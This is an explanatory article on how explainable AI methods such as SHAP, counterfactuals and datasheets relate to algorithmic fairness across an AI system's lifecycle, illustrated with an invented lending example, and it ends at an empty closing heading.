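# Explainable AI and fairness: who benefits from which explanation, and at what stage of a system's life

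## What do "explanation", "fairness" and "lifecycle" mean here?

Explainable AI (XAI) means methods and documents that help a person understand some aspect of an AI system. It is needed because the most accurate models are often so complex that even specialists cannot follow how they reach a result. The neighbouring field of algorithmic fairness studies whether systems that score, rank or sort people treat them justly. Many researchers and policymakers expect explanations to make AI systems fairer, since people who can see why a system produces its outputs should be able to spot unfair treatment and correct it. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer et al., 2024) collected such claims from 175 articles and found many of the claims vague about which explanations and which kind of fairness they concerned.

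An invented example helps to distinguish the meanings. A lender uses a model to estimate how likely each applicant for a personal loan is to repay. The model uses the applicant's income, debts, late payments, years in the current job and postcode to produce a score from 0 to 100. The lender approves applicants whose score is high enough.

### Kinds of explanation

People ask different things about such a model. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), a paper on IBM's open-source toolkit of explanation methods, lists the questions that one large financial institution wanted to answer. Which features matter most to the model's decisions in general? Which features drove this decision? What is the smallest change that would alter that decision? Do similar applicants get the same result? Researchers call an explanation of the whole model *global* and an explanation of a single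 decision *local*.

*Feature attribution* is the usual way to explain what drove a decision. It assigns each input feature a share of the model's output. Suppose the average applicant scores 55 and one rejected applicant scores 40. An attribution might subtract 12 points for her income and 8 for her late payments, and add 5 for her long time in one job. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players.

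A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the inputs would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got a loan if she earned £45,000. The lender can tell her this without disclosing how the model works. Several such statements are usually true at once, since she might also have got the loan by clearing a debt. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change is not always the most useful one to report, because she may be unable to make it. A counterfactual explanation also describes only the model, so a higher income would raise her score whether or not it made her likelier to repay.

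The model learned from past loans, so an explanation can point to those loans instead of to features. *Training data attribution*, which *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) classes as a form of explanation by example, traces a prediction back to the training examples that raised or lowered it the most. For the rejected applicant, these might be a few dozen old defaults by people in her line of work. Researchers could test a past loan's effect directly by deleting it, retraining the model and checking whether her score changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this takes far too much computing in most cases, so researchers estimate the effect from how the model would change if that loan counted slightly more in training.

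The lender could also avoid the problem by building a model that a person can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Lundberg and Lee remark that a simple model is its own best explanation. Evidence from lending suggests that using one can cause only a small loss of accuracy. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, ran a public contest on real applications for home equity credit lines. Most entrants built a black box (a model whose workings nobody can read) and then explained it. Arya and colleagues entered a model of two rules with three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model of any kind, and it took first place in a test where data scientists had to predict each model's output from its explanations. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) presents another readable model for this dataset,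 which was no less accurate than a black box. Both results come from one table of credit records, so they show little about models for images or free text.

Some explanations are documents about the system. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the *model card*, a one- to two-page record that names the developer, the intended uses and the uses to avoid, and reports the model's performance by group. They also want results for combinations of groups, and cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to show why. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people, but missed that the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs, so Black women could get neither kind of job. A *datasheet* is a similar document for a dataset.

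Whether such documents count as explainable AI depends on the definition. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a narrow sense, which covers only a model's inner workings, from a broad sense, which covers any information that improves someone's understanding of the system, including its data, its purpose and the setting of its use. The paper adopts the broad sense, under which a model's classification rates are themselves a form of XAI. In the survey, written by a partly overlapping team, Deck and colleagues object that anyone can check a formal fairness criterion from those rates without using XAI methods. The claim that explainable AI helps fairness is much easier to defend in the broad sense, but evidence for that claim may not show that feature attributions or counterfactuals help anyone.

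### Sensitive features and proxies

Most formal definitions of fairness compare groups defined by a *sensitive feature*, a characteristic such as sex or race for which unequal treatment is a particular concern. In lending, for example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits creditors from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age.

Withholding the sensitive feature from a model often fails as a precaution, because other features can act as a *proxy*, meaning that they carry information about the sensitive one. A postcode, for example, may be a proxy for ethnicity. Weak proxies also add up. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. A whole browsing history can combine many such correlations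 to predict a person's sex with fair accuracy. A model with enough proxies can infer the missing feature and make essentially the same decisions as it would have made with it. A lender that never records the feature also cannot directly compute the comparisons that follow.

### Three criteria, one lender

Suppose the lender's applicants fall into two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 60 would repay a loan, and in group B, 40 would. The share of a group that would repay is its *base rate*.

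| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| Approved and repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved and default | 12 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Share of approved who repay | 80% | 80% |

*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates. The lender fails it, with 60% against 30%.

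*Equalized odds* requires that two error-related rates match across groups. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the lender approves, here 48 of 60 in group A and 24 of 40 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default that the lender approves all the same, 12 of 40 and 6 of 60. The lender fails on both. (In work on criminal courts "positive" normally means high risk, so that a false positive there harms the defendant. Here it is a loan that goes bad.)

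*Predictive parity* requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group. The lender meets this requirement because 80% repay in each.

Each criterion addresses a different complaint. A reliable payer in group B has a 40% chance of rejection, twice that of a reliable payer in group A, which violates equalized odds. Demographic parity ignores repayment, so a lender could abuse it by selecting applicants carefully in one group and approving the same share of the other at random, which would build up a record of defaults for the second group. Predictive parity suits a lender who wants approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in each group, but even a calibrated score does not guarantee it. In a test on US credit scores in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), the most accurate rule produced approvals that were correct 91% of the time for white applicants and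 79% for Black applicants.

A real lender would struggle to fill in the table because it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It can observe approval rates and predictive parity, but it has to estimate the rates behind equalized odds. Figures for small groups are also noisy, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues for statistical tests instead of the common practice of comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold.

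### Why the criteria conflict

The lender cannot repair its failures one by one, because the base rates tie the figures together. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation for scores that predict reoffending. In the lender's terms, with p for the base rate, PPV for the share of approved applicants who repay, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, it reads:

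FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For group A this gives 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, and for group B 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.10, as in the table. If the lender raises group B's true positive rate to 80% and keeps predictive parity, it approves 40 people from B, of whom 32 repay and 8 default. The false positive rate in B rises to 8 in 60, about 13%, still far below the 30% in A. When p differs between the groups and PPV is the same, equal true positive rates mean that the false positive rates must be unequal. The practical exception is a lender that never approves anyone who goes on to default. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) reaches a similar result for numerical risk scores.

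Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for a simpler reason. A group's approval rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different p, their approval rates can match only when TPR equals FPR. The lender's score is then useless, because it leads the lender to approve good and bad payers equally often.

Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) show in *Fairness Metrics* that demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together. The lender could satisfy both by approving 40 people from each group, with 32 repaying in each. But reliable payers would then have a 53% chance of a loan in A and an 80% chance in B. Of the 60 people rejected in each group, 28 would have repaid in A and 8 in B. The two criteria can no longer hold together if predictive parity must cover the rejected as well as the approved. Smola and Smola (2026) prove the general version for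 scores in *The Pokémon Theorem*. When base rates differ, no score satisfies any two of the three underlying notions unless it is perfect or carries no information about the outcome.

They also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. Many criteria compare the average of some quantity in the two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, some other quantity will still differ after the lender has equalised everything on its list. Passing a set of fairness tests therefore shows only that the model meets those criteria. The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, though, because it treats every statistical difference between groups as a violation, including differences that nobody would call unjust.

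Somebody therefore has to choose a definition of fairness, and the choice affects profit. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) compared lending rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Under one assumption about the cost of defaults, a single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Requiring only equal true positive rates earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

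### Formal and perceived fairness

All of these criteria belong to *formal fairness*, which defines fairness as a mathematical condition on a model's outputs or behaviour. Formal fairness also includes individual criteria, which require a model to treat similar people alike, but someone has to define "similar". *Perceived fairness* is how fair people judge a system or decision to be, and researchers measure it with questionnaires.

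Deck and colleagues divide perceived fairness into parts, following Colquitt, a researcher on justice in organisations. *Distributive* fairness concerns the outcome, such as whether a rejected loan applicant thinks she deserved the loan. *Procedural* fairness concerns how the lender reached its decision, for instance whether it should have looked at her postcode. *Informational* fairness concerns whether what the lender told her was honest, specific and on time. Colquitt and Rodell, whom the mapping paper cites, distinguish these three and a fourth, *interpersonal* fairness, which concerns whether the lender treated her with respect.

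Formal and perceived fairness can change independently. A clear and candid rejection letter may improve the applicant's opinion of the lender without changing any number in the table. She sees only her letter, not the approval rates, so she could hardly know that they stayed the same. Deck and colleagues, in the mapping paper, therefore want perceptions to be appropriate and do not treat favourable ones as a success in themselves.

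### The lifecycle

An AI system's *lifecycle* is the series of stages from the first idea to daily use. The mapping paper combines two earlier schemes into eight stages, which look like this at the lender:

1. Problem formulation: the lender decides what the model should predict and why.
2. Data collection: it gathers past applications and repayment records.
3. Data analysis: it describes and cleans the data, and might notice here that the base rates are 60% and 40%.
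4. Feature selection: it keeps, combines or drops features such as the postcode.
5. Model construction: it picks a training algorithm and trains the model.
6. Model evaluation: it tests the model against its objectives and adjusts it.
7. Deployment: it connects the model to the software that handles applications.
8. Inference and usage: the model scores real applicants, with effects on them, on the business and on society.

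Early choices, such as how to define "repay", can be easy to overlook. In the US Federal Reserve data that *Classification* analyses, a person counted as a bad risk after falling 90 days behind on any one account. A different definition could change both base rates and therefore every figure in the table.

The work seldom moves straight from the first stage to the last. If evaluation shows the gap between true positive rates of 80% and 60%, the lender may go back to collect more records from group B, reconsider a feature, or ask whether it set the right objective. The stage also limits which explanations are possible. A datasheet can be written before any model exists, while a counterfactual requires a model to query.

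## Why ask what kind of explanation, which fairness goal, how, and for whom?

AI policy statements tend to mention explanations and fairness together. Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, reports that of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability, 26 also mention fairness. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, go further and call explainability the foundation of responsible AI, including fairness, privacy and safety. In their example of a home loan, if SHAP or LIME shows that an applicant's gender contributed most to her rejection, the developers have found a bias that they must correct.

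The example works only if the attribution is accurate, the unfairness lies in the use of gender, the developers look at the attribution, and they then repair the model. Any of these conditions can fail. For instance, a lender that obeys anti-discrimination law will usually leave gender out of the model, so SHAP will produce no figure for it. Deck and colleagues surveyed what researchers claim about explanations and fairness, and on what evidence. They presented the survey at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in computing.

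### How the survey collected its claims

They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and a preprint server for texts that mentioned AI, fairness and a term for explanation or transparency. By September 2022 they had 1,003 records. They removed duplicates, anything older than 2016 and texts that did not deal with both subjects, which left 122 articles. They then followed citations from these in both directions until they found no new articles, which brought the total to 175.

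They sorted the claims using grounded theory, a qualitative research method in which the categories come from the material instead of a prior theory. They looked mainly at introductions, discussions and conclusions, gave each claim a specific label, and noted the evidence behind it. They then merged the labels in rounds until they had seven categories.

Of the 175 articles, 84 tested a method or framework on data, 76 made conceptual contributions and only 29 studied people (some did more than one). Most of the evidence is therefore about what software computes on a dataset, with much less on whether people who receive an explanation judge or act more fairly.

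Deck and colleagues could not obtain 117 of the 300 texts they wanted to read in full. They also discarded articles that linked explanation and fairness too vaguely to yield any claim, so the survey probably understates how vague the literature is.

### Seven claims

1. *Explanations achieve fairness in general.* It seems hard to call a decision fair if nobody can understand it. But comparing approval rates takes no explanation, and a perfectly readable model can still treat people unjustly.
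2. *Explanations help people report on formal fairness.* Approval and error rates do not show how a model reached its decisions, whereas an attribution may show that it used a sensitive feature. A model that gives the sensitive feature little weight can still produce unequal outcomes, however, because of proxies or different base rates.
3. *Explanations help people find the sources of unfairness.* Some methods divide a gap between groups among the input features, and others pick out individual cases in the training data. Every such search presupposes a definition of unfairness, and many methods count only cases where two people who differ in nothing but the sensitive feature get different results.
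4. *Explanations help people mitigate unfairness.* Developers can drop a feature that LIME flags, or penalise the model during training for relying on it. This can harm the people it is meant to help: if some college applicants can afford coaching and retakes, the same test score means different things in different groups, and a model that ignores group will misread it.
5. *Explanations inform human judgement of fairness.* Someone who sees the reasons for a decision can compare them with the law or with her own moral sense. But the organisation that supplies the explanation also chooses it, and has an incentive to pick the one least likely to reveal an unfair decision.
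6. *Explanations improve perceptions of fairness.* People may think better of a process that somebody has explained to them. In the studies that the survey cites, ratings depended mostly on whether the outcome was favourable, and explanations could raise them even when the scenario suggested that the model was unfair.
7. *Explanations let people apply their own notions of fairness.* A loan officer could overrule a decision that rests on bad reasons, or an applicant could tell developers which features to leave out. SHAP and LIME show mainly whether a model uses sensitive features, which is an unreliable sign of unfairness, so the officer may have little to go on and simply approve what the model recommends.

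An appendix to the survey lists the articles that support each claim and those that criticise it. The same article can appear under several claims, and on both sides of one. Counting the entries gives these totals:

| Claim | Articles in support | Critical articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Achieve fairness in general | 17 | 2 |
| Report on formal fairness | 61 | 10 |
| Find sources of unfairness | 44 | 2 |
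| Mitigate unfairness | 39 | 2 |
| Inform human judgement | 48 | 39 |
| Improve perceptions | 22 | 7 |
| Apply own notions of fairness | 21 | 2 |

Only the claim about human judgement has drawn about as much criticism as support, but that does not make the other claims safer. For mitigation, 39 articles support the claim and two criticise it, yet many mitigation methods start by looking for reliance on sensitive features, so they have the same problem with proxies.

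### Learning about unfairness and changing it

A person can use an explanation to learn that a system is unfair or to make it fairer, but doing the first does not guarantee that she can do the second. The survey takes this distinction from *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021), which describes two ways to satisfy a goal. Fairness is *substantially* satisfied when the system is fair, and *epistemically* satisfied for a particular person when she can tell whether it is fair.

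Langer and colleagues argue that explanations can contribute to the epistemic side of every goal, but not always to the substantial side. How closely the two are linked depends on the goal. A doctor who understands why a system recommends a treatment can decide more independently, so understanding alone increases her autonomy. A regulator may learn how a system breaks an ethical rule, but the system will keep breaking it until someone intervenes.

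Reporting on unfairness, tracing its sources and informing judgement are ways of learning about a system, while mitigating unfairness and applying one's own notions of fairness are ways of changing it. Improving perceptions need not involve either. The two uses can also merge, as when some developers add a penalty based on SHAP values to the training procedure, which changes the model without anyone reading an explanation. If explainable AI means helping a person understand something, it is doubtful whether such a penalty counts.

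Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) make a similar distinction in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*. They class fairness as a property of the system, so achieving it requires changing the system's design or training. They therefore warn against trying to fix a biased system only through the interface that explains it.

### Three faults and four questions

Deck and colleagues repeatedly found three faults. The simplest is vagueness, as when some authors write that explainability can "guarantee fairness" without saying which of several conflicting kinds of fairness they mean.

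Other claims lack normative grounds, meaning a reason why the chosen goal is morally right. Many articles treat any reliance on a sensitive feature as unfair without justifying this. Binns, a researcher cited in the survey, points out that this view assumes differences between groups come from personal choices. If they come from past discrimination instead, a model that ignores group membership may preserve the disadvantage.

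The remaining fault is a mismatch between the goal and what the method can do. An author may have good reasons to want equal approval rates but propose SHAP, which does not compare them. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) suggest why such mismatches are common in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*. Fairness researchers have mostly defined fairness by outcomes, but explanation methods are supposed to show whether the process was fair, and nobody has developed equally precise measures for that.

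The survey shows that the faults are widespread but does not count how many claims have each one. As a remedy, it recommends that anyone who links explanations to fairness specify what kind of explanation they use, which fairness goal it serves, how it serves that goal, and who benefits.

Naming the method and the goal removes most of the vagueness, and having to explain how the method serves the goal tends to expose a mismatch between them. The four questions help less with missing normative grounds, because an author can answer them all without saying why the goal is the right one, unless "which goal" is taken to include "why that goal". An author can also say who benefits without saying who loses.

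### Making "SHAP makes lending fairer" testable

The lender in the previous section approves 80% of the reliable payers in group A and 60% of those in group B. For this lender, "SHAP makes lending fairer" could mean many things. A claim that answers the four questions might read: "When developers evaluate the model, SHAP values averaged over the reliable payers in each group help them find and repair features that wrongly lower scores in group B. The repaired model approves more reliable payers in group B, which cuts the gap in true positive rates from 20 percentage points to 5."

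Suppose the average SHAP values show that a short time in the current job takes 7 points from a typical reliable payer in group B and 1 point from one in group A. The values don't show the reason for this difference, so the developers look into how the lender records employment and discover that it counts every renewed temporary contract as a new job. They correct the records and retrain the model. The true positive rate in group B rises to 75%, as the lender now approves 30 of the group's 40 reliable payers instead of 24.

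| Question | Answer | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What kind of explanation? | SHAP values, averaged by group | Changing an applicant's job history moves the score roughly as the SHAP values suggest |
| Which fairness goal? | Equal true positive rates | An argument that wrongly rejecting reliable payers is the injustice that matters most here, and repayment data to measure it |
| How? | Developers spot a misleading feature, repair it and retrain | Developers with SHAP narrow the gap further than developers without it |
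| Who benefits? | Reliable payers in group B | More of them get loans, and the lender does not reject more reliable payers in group A |

The evidence on "how" is the hardest to get. Developers who know about the gap might close much of it without SHAP, by testing each feature in turn or moving the cut-off. A fair test would randomly assign teams to see either the error rates for each group alone or those rates plus the SHAP values, then compare the gaps that remain. A before-and-after comparison at a single lender cannot separate the effect of SHAP from the effect of paying attention to the problem.

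The last row matters because the lender can close the gap without making anyone in group B better off. If it rejected 12 more reliable payers in group A, both groups would have a true positive rate of 60%. To learn which rejected applicants would have repaid, the lender could lend to a random sample of people it would normally turn down, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

The same slogan could instead mean that printing SHAP values in the lender's rejection letters would help applicants feel properly informed. The beneficiaries would then be rejected applicants, the goal would be informational fairness, and the test would be a questionnaire.

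### Other attempts to specify the link

Langer and colleagues made a similar complaint before Deck and colleagues did. They collected more than 100 publications that recommend explanations for various purposes, and matched each purpose with the people most likely to care about it. Of the 34 publications they listed for fairness, 31 had not tested the link between explanations and fairness, and the other three had mixed results, in which some explanations helped and others had no effect. They also set out the steps from method to goal, in which a method produces information, the information improves someone's understanding, and that understanding helps to achieve the goal. Separating these steps is a useful expansion of "how" because an explanation can fail at any of them.

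*Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) sets out nine requirements for explanation tools and checks four tools against them, using records of US defendants and their COMPAS scores, which estimate the risk of reoffending. All four tools could identify influential features. None could reveal problems that arose during data preparation or show the effect of features that a user had marked as sensitive. IBM's toolkit met six of the nine requirements and LIME met three. The checks recorded only whether a tool had a function, so meeting all nine would not show that the functions work.

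Balkır and colleagues searched the main archive of natural language processing research for papers that cited common explanation methods and mentioned fairness or bias. Only a handful had used the methods to investigate bias. All of these used feature attribution, and all but one used it only to illustrate a point with a few examples. Most concerned hate speech, where an accurate explanation can still mislead. For example, a classifier may wrongly flag posts in which members of a group use a reclaimed slur among themselves. The attribution correctly points to the slur, but a reader who does not know about this usage will not see the mistake. Deciding whom an explanation is for therefore has to include considering what they already know.

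The survey has little on language models, and its search ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tested the link in smaller language models, which they trained to classify biographies and human rights cases. They applied some methods meant to make the models fairer and others meant to make them base their answers on the passages people consider relevant. They found that fairness and explainability were unrelated, which is evidence against the idea that the two improve together automatically. But nobody in the experiments acted on an explanation, so it is still an open question whether a developer could use one to achieve the other.

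More recently, Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reviewed over 300 publications and asked whether explanations are themselves fair. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their group and both get the loan. The explanations nevertheless count debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. They require that

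P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation that an applicant gets, X_rel is the set of features relevant to the task, and a and b are two groups. Among applicants with the same relevant features, the explanations must not depend on the group. This adds a goal that the lender could meet or miss whatever its approval rates. The goal still needs normative grounds, because someone has to decide which features are relevant. If the lender counts postcode as relevant, explanations can differ by postcode and still satisfy the condition. Popoola and Sheppard also want all groups to be equally able to understand and act on explanations, and they note that no existing metric measures this.

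### How far the evidence supports the optimistic view

Baker and Xiang do have evidence for a link, but it supports narrower claims than the one in their title. They describe a study of models that predict reoffending among juveniles. Error rates established that the models treated men and foreigners unfairly, wrongly labelling them as future reoffenders more often than others. LIME suggested a cause by showing that the models relied largely on characteristics that a young person cannot change, such as sex and nationality.

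Their other cases combine the two kinds of tool similarly. Gopher, for example, searches for groups of training records whose removal would reduce a measured bias and describes them to the developer. In an interactive tool for loan decisions, people without technical training marked decisions as unfair and suggested different weights for the features. The resulting model was fairer on a measure of disparate impact, although the tool's designers cautioned that people may introduce their own biases. In each case we can identify the explanation, the fairness measure it served and who used it. The cases are a good argument for treating explanations as one tool among several, as Deck and colleagues do, but they do not show that fairness depends on explanations.

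Pi reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that explainability does not suffice for responsible AI and that the field lacks an established mechanism connecting it to the other goals. The four questions are a way to look for such a mechanism case by case, but they leave out timing. If the lender's developers see SHAP values during evaluation, they can correct a feature and retrain the model. If they first see those values a year after deployment, any correction comes too late for the reliable payers the lender has already turned away. Deck and colleagues ended their survey by calling for a map of the uses of explanation across the whole lifecycle.

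## Which fairness goals arise at which stage?

In July 2024, Deck and colleagues presented a map of fairness goals across a system's lifecycle at the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness. Other researchers had already traced where bias enters during the lifecycle, but most considered only formal fairness. Deck and colleagues reviewed work from computer science, philosophy, law, psychology and the social sciences, and grouped the demands they found into eight fairness goals, keeping to those they thought explanations could serve. Each goal is broad, so a lender that adopts formal fairness, for example, still has to choose a specific objective, such as equal true positive rates.

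The table lists the goals in lifecycle order. The last column continues the invented example of the lender.

| Goal | Meaning | Stage | Explanations proposed | Use by the lender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness understanding | Knowing enough about fairness and the setting to choose specific objectives | Problem formulation | Differences in base rates, trials of several fairness metrics | Managers see that the criteria conflict and choose equal true positive rates |
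| Data fairness | Finding and addressing unfair flaws in the data | Data collection, data analysis, feature selection | Datasheets, descriptive statistics, charts | Analysts learn how staff recorded each applicant's employment |
| Formal fairness | Finding and addressing model properties that violate a mathematical criterion | Model construction, model evaluation | Outcome statistics by group, features that drive a gap | Developers compare true positive rates, then average SHAP values by group |
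| Perceived fairness | Helping people, especially those affected, to judge the system's fairness appropriately | Model evaluation, deployment, inference and usage | Information about the model, its data and its use | Past applicants discuss whether the model should use postcodes |
| Fairness with human oversight | Helping decision-makers to use their discretion fairly | Inference and usage | Similar cases, uncertainty, evidence for each possible decision | A loan officer compares a borderline applicant with similar past borrowers |
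| Empowering fairness | Enabling affected people to contest or improve an outcome | Inference and usage | Counterfactual explanations, contact persons, guidance on redress | A rejection letter names a debt to clear and a person who handles complaints |
| Long-term fairness | Noticing and correcting unfair effects over time | Inference and usage, and all later versions | Monitoring of fairness metrics | Analysts check approval and repayment by group every quarter |
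| Informational fairness | Giving truthful, understandable and relevant information about the other seven goals | All stages | The information is itself the goal | The lender publishes its fairness objective and its reasons |

### Before a model exists

Fairness understanding comes first because the objectives the lender sets in problem formulation guide all its later work. But the lender needs results from later stages to set those objectives well. It learns the groups' base rates only when it analyses its records, and it needs at least a trial model to see what it would give up to meet each criterion. Deck and colleagues therefore expect this understanding to grow over several rounds, in which the lender may revise its objectives.

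Explanations may change people's views on deliberately giving a model a sensitive feature. For instance, an explanation might show that a short time in the current job is a weaker sign of loan default in group B than in group A. Anti-discrimination law may still forbid a lender to use such a model.

Data fairness arises as a goal when people gather, describe and select data. During data collection, a datasheet on how staff recorded employment could have revealed the lender's error with temporary contracts, long before its developers found it with SHAP.

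Correcting the records solves that problem because the records were wrong. But accurate data can also reflect an injustice, for example if people in group B lose their jobs more often because employers discriminate against them. A datasheet can then only alert the lender to the moral question of whether to hold a short time in the job against these applicants. Deck and colleagues extend data fairness to feature selection partly for this reason, since developers may drop a feature they cannot justify.

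Some methods search for the training records or features that cause unfair outputs. They need a trained model, so they connect data fairness to formal fairness. Deck and colleagues caution that these methods often depend on questionable assumptions about what causes what and which influences are unfair.

### While developers build and test the model

Formal fairness belongs to the loop between model construction and evaluation, because developers can calculate fairness metrics as soon as they have a first prototype, then adjust the model and recalculate them. It includes statistical criteria such as equalized odds and causal ones such as *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that an applicant would have received the same decision if she had belonged to the other group. Deck and colleagues recommend starting with plain outcome statistics, such as true positive rates by group. Feature-level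 explanations can then suggest what drives any gap between groups, but Deck and colleagues warn developers not to treat them as proof that a model is fair.

Explanations can also reveal unequal *recourse*, which approval rates don't measure. Recourse is an affected person's ability to get a better outcome by changing something within her control. Suppose rejected applicants in group A could typically get a loan after clearing £1,000 of debt, while those in group B would have to clear £3,000. Developers could find this difference before launch by computing a counterfactual explanation for every rejected applicant in the test data and comparing the groups. People usually recommend this method for applicants, but it can also help developers several stages earlier.

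Deck and colleagues assign perceived fairness to the stages from model evaluation onwards, mainly because most researchers have measured it by showing people a finished model or a mock-up. They acknowledge that it can matter at any stage. The timing affects what people can change by giving their opinions. Loan applicants can object to a system's whole objective if a lender consults them during problem formulation. If it consults them during evaluation, they can still get a feature removed, but complaints about a live system mostly help later applicants.

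Because the goal is appropriate perceptions, an explanation can succeed by lowering an applicant's opinion of the lender, for instance by revealing that the model uses her postcode. But the lender can't tell whether her opinion is appropriate until it has decided what fair treatment requires. A lender that only wants good ratings may end up *fairwashing*, or giving explanations that make an unfair model look fair.

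### Once the model is in use

Five of the eight goals apply during inference and usage, so the lender cannot choose an explanation from the stage alone. The loan officer needs one before she decides, the applicant needs one afterwards, and whoever monitors the system needs a summary of many decisions.

Deck and colleagues use the phrase "fairness with human oversight" because the goal includes achieving fairness *despite* human oversight as well as through it. Laws and guidelines often demand oversight, but a loan officer may add her own biases or simply accept whatever the model recommends. Miller's "evaluative AI", one proposal they cite, would give the officer evidence for and against each possible decision instead of reasons for a single recommendation. She might see that an applicant's late payments count against approval and that many years in the same job count in favour.

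Empowering fairness arises after the model has scored someone, because people need a decision to contest or improve on. Deck and colleagues draw on Vredenburgh's work on the right to explanation. Vredenburgh argues that people should be able to find out who is accountable for past unfair treatment and to improve their future prospects. A counterfactual explanation helps mainly with improving prospects. If the lender has recorded a late payment that never happened, the applicant also needs to know whom to ask for a correction, so Deck and colleagues propose including contact persons in explanations. They also suggest platforms where affected people can share their outcomes, which could reveal differences between groups.

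Long-term fairness is a separate goal because a model that passes its tests at launch can become unfair later. A lender's error rates change as the economy and the pool of applicants change. The lender's own decisions also affect future applications, since someone who cannot get a loan cannot build up a record of repaying one and may look just as risky the next time she applies.

Detailed counterfactual explanations can support empowering fairness but harm long-term fairness. If the lender tells applicants exactly how to reach the cut-off, some may raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. People with good financial advice would probably do this more easily than others. The paper mainly proposes monitoring metrics for long-term fairness, and it leaves anticipating such effects to methods that researchers have yet to develop.

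### Informational fairness at every stage

Colquitt's informational fairness concerns what an organisation tells someone about a decision. Deck and colleagues extend it to include openness about the whole system. They take much of this from Loi and others' idea of *design publicity*, in which an organisation publishes the goals and values behind a system and shows how the design puts them into practice.

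For the lender, this would mean justifying its choice of equal true positive rates and admitting what it gave up. It would also describe where its records came from and what a loan officer may overrule, and report any harmful effects it discovered later. Most applicants would see this information only when they apply, but the lender has to write much of it down years earlier, while it is making these choices. If nobody records why the managers chose an objective, the lender may have to reconstruct its reasons after someone complains.

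### Does the map need the broad sense of explainable AI?

The first four stages would be almost empty without the broad sense of explanation, which counts any information that improves someone's understanding of the system, because a lender without a model has no inner workings to explain. Under the narrow sense, only feature attributions and counterfactual explanations would remain, and these mainly serve the goals from formal to empowering fairness. Deck and colleagues point out that these methods alone do not provide other information people need to judge a system, such as its outcome statistics, the values that guided its development and the social setting of its use.

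The broad sense, however, also covers a quarterly table of approval rates and even the phone number of the person who handles complaints. On this reading, the claim that explainable AI can support fairness at every stage means little more than that people who know more about a system are better placed to make it fair. Few would dispute this, but it is not a reason to develop new explanation methods.

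The definition also counts a method as explainable AI only if it improves someone's understanding. Strictly speaking, a SHAP chart that confuses a loan officer would not qualify, so its failure would not count against explainable AI. The link between explainable AI and informational fairness is true by definition, because Deck and colleagues treat the explanation as the goal itself.

International standards use narrower terms. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two standards bodies, defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It notes that data analytics tools and fairness frameworks can also help people understand a system, but leaves them out of its scope. A March 2025 draft of the specification defines *transparency*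 separately, as the communication of appropriate information about a system to relevant stakeholders, which can include design goals, data sources and how people labelled the data.

Under these definitions, the lender's SHAP values and counterfactual explanations belong to explainability, its published objective belongs to transparency, and its comparison of approval rates is a fairness measurement. Separating them makes it easier to test what each does for fairness. But a lender that looked only for "explainability" might overlook the datasheet that would have revealed its employment error. The categories also overlap somewhat, since the specification has a section on explaining data.

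The broad sense is more useful when a lender is deciding what people need to know. It works for claims about benefits only if the author also names the particular explanation, as the survey's first question requires.

### What the map leaves open

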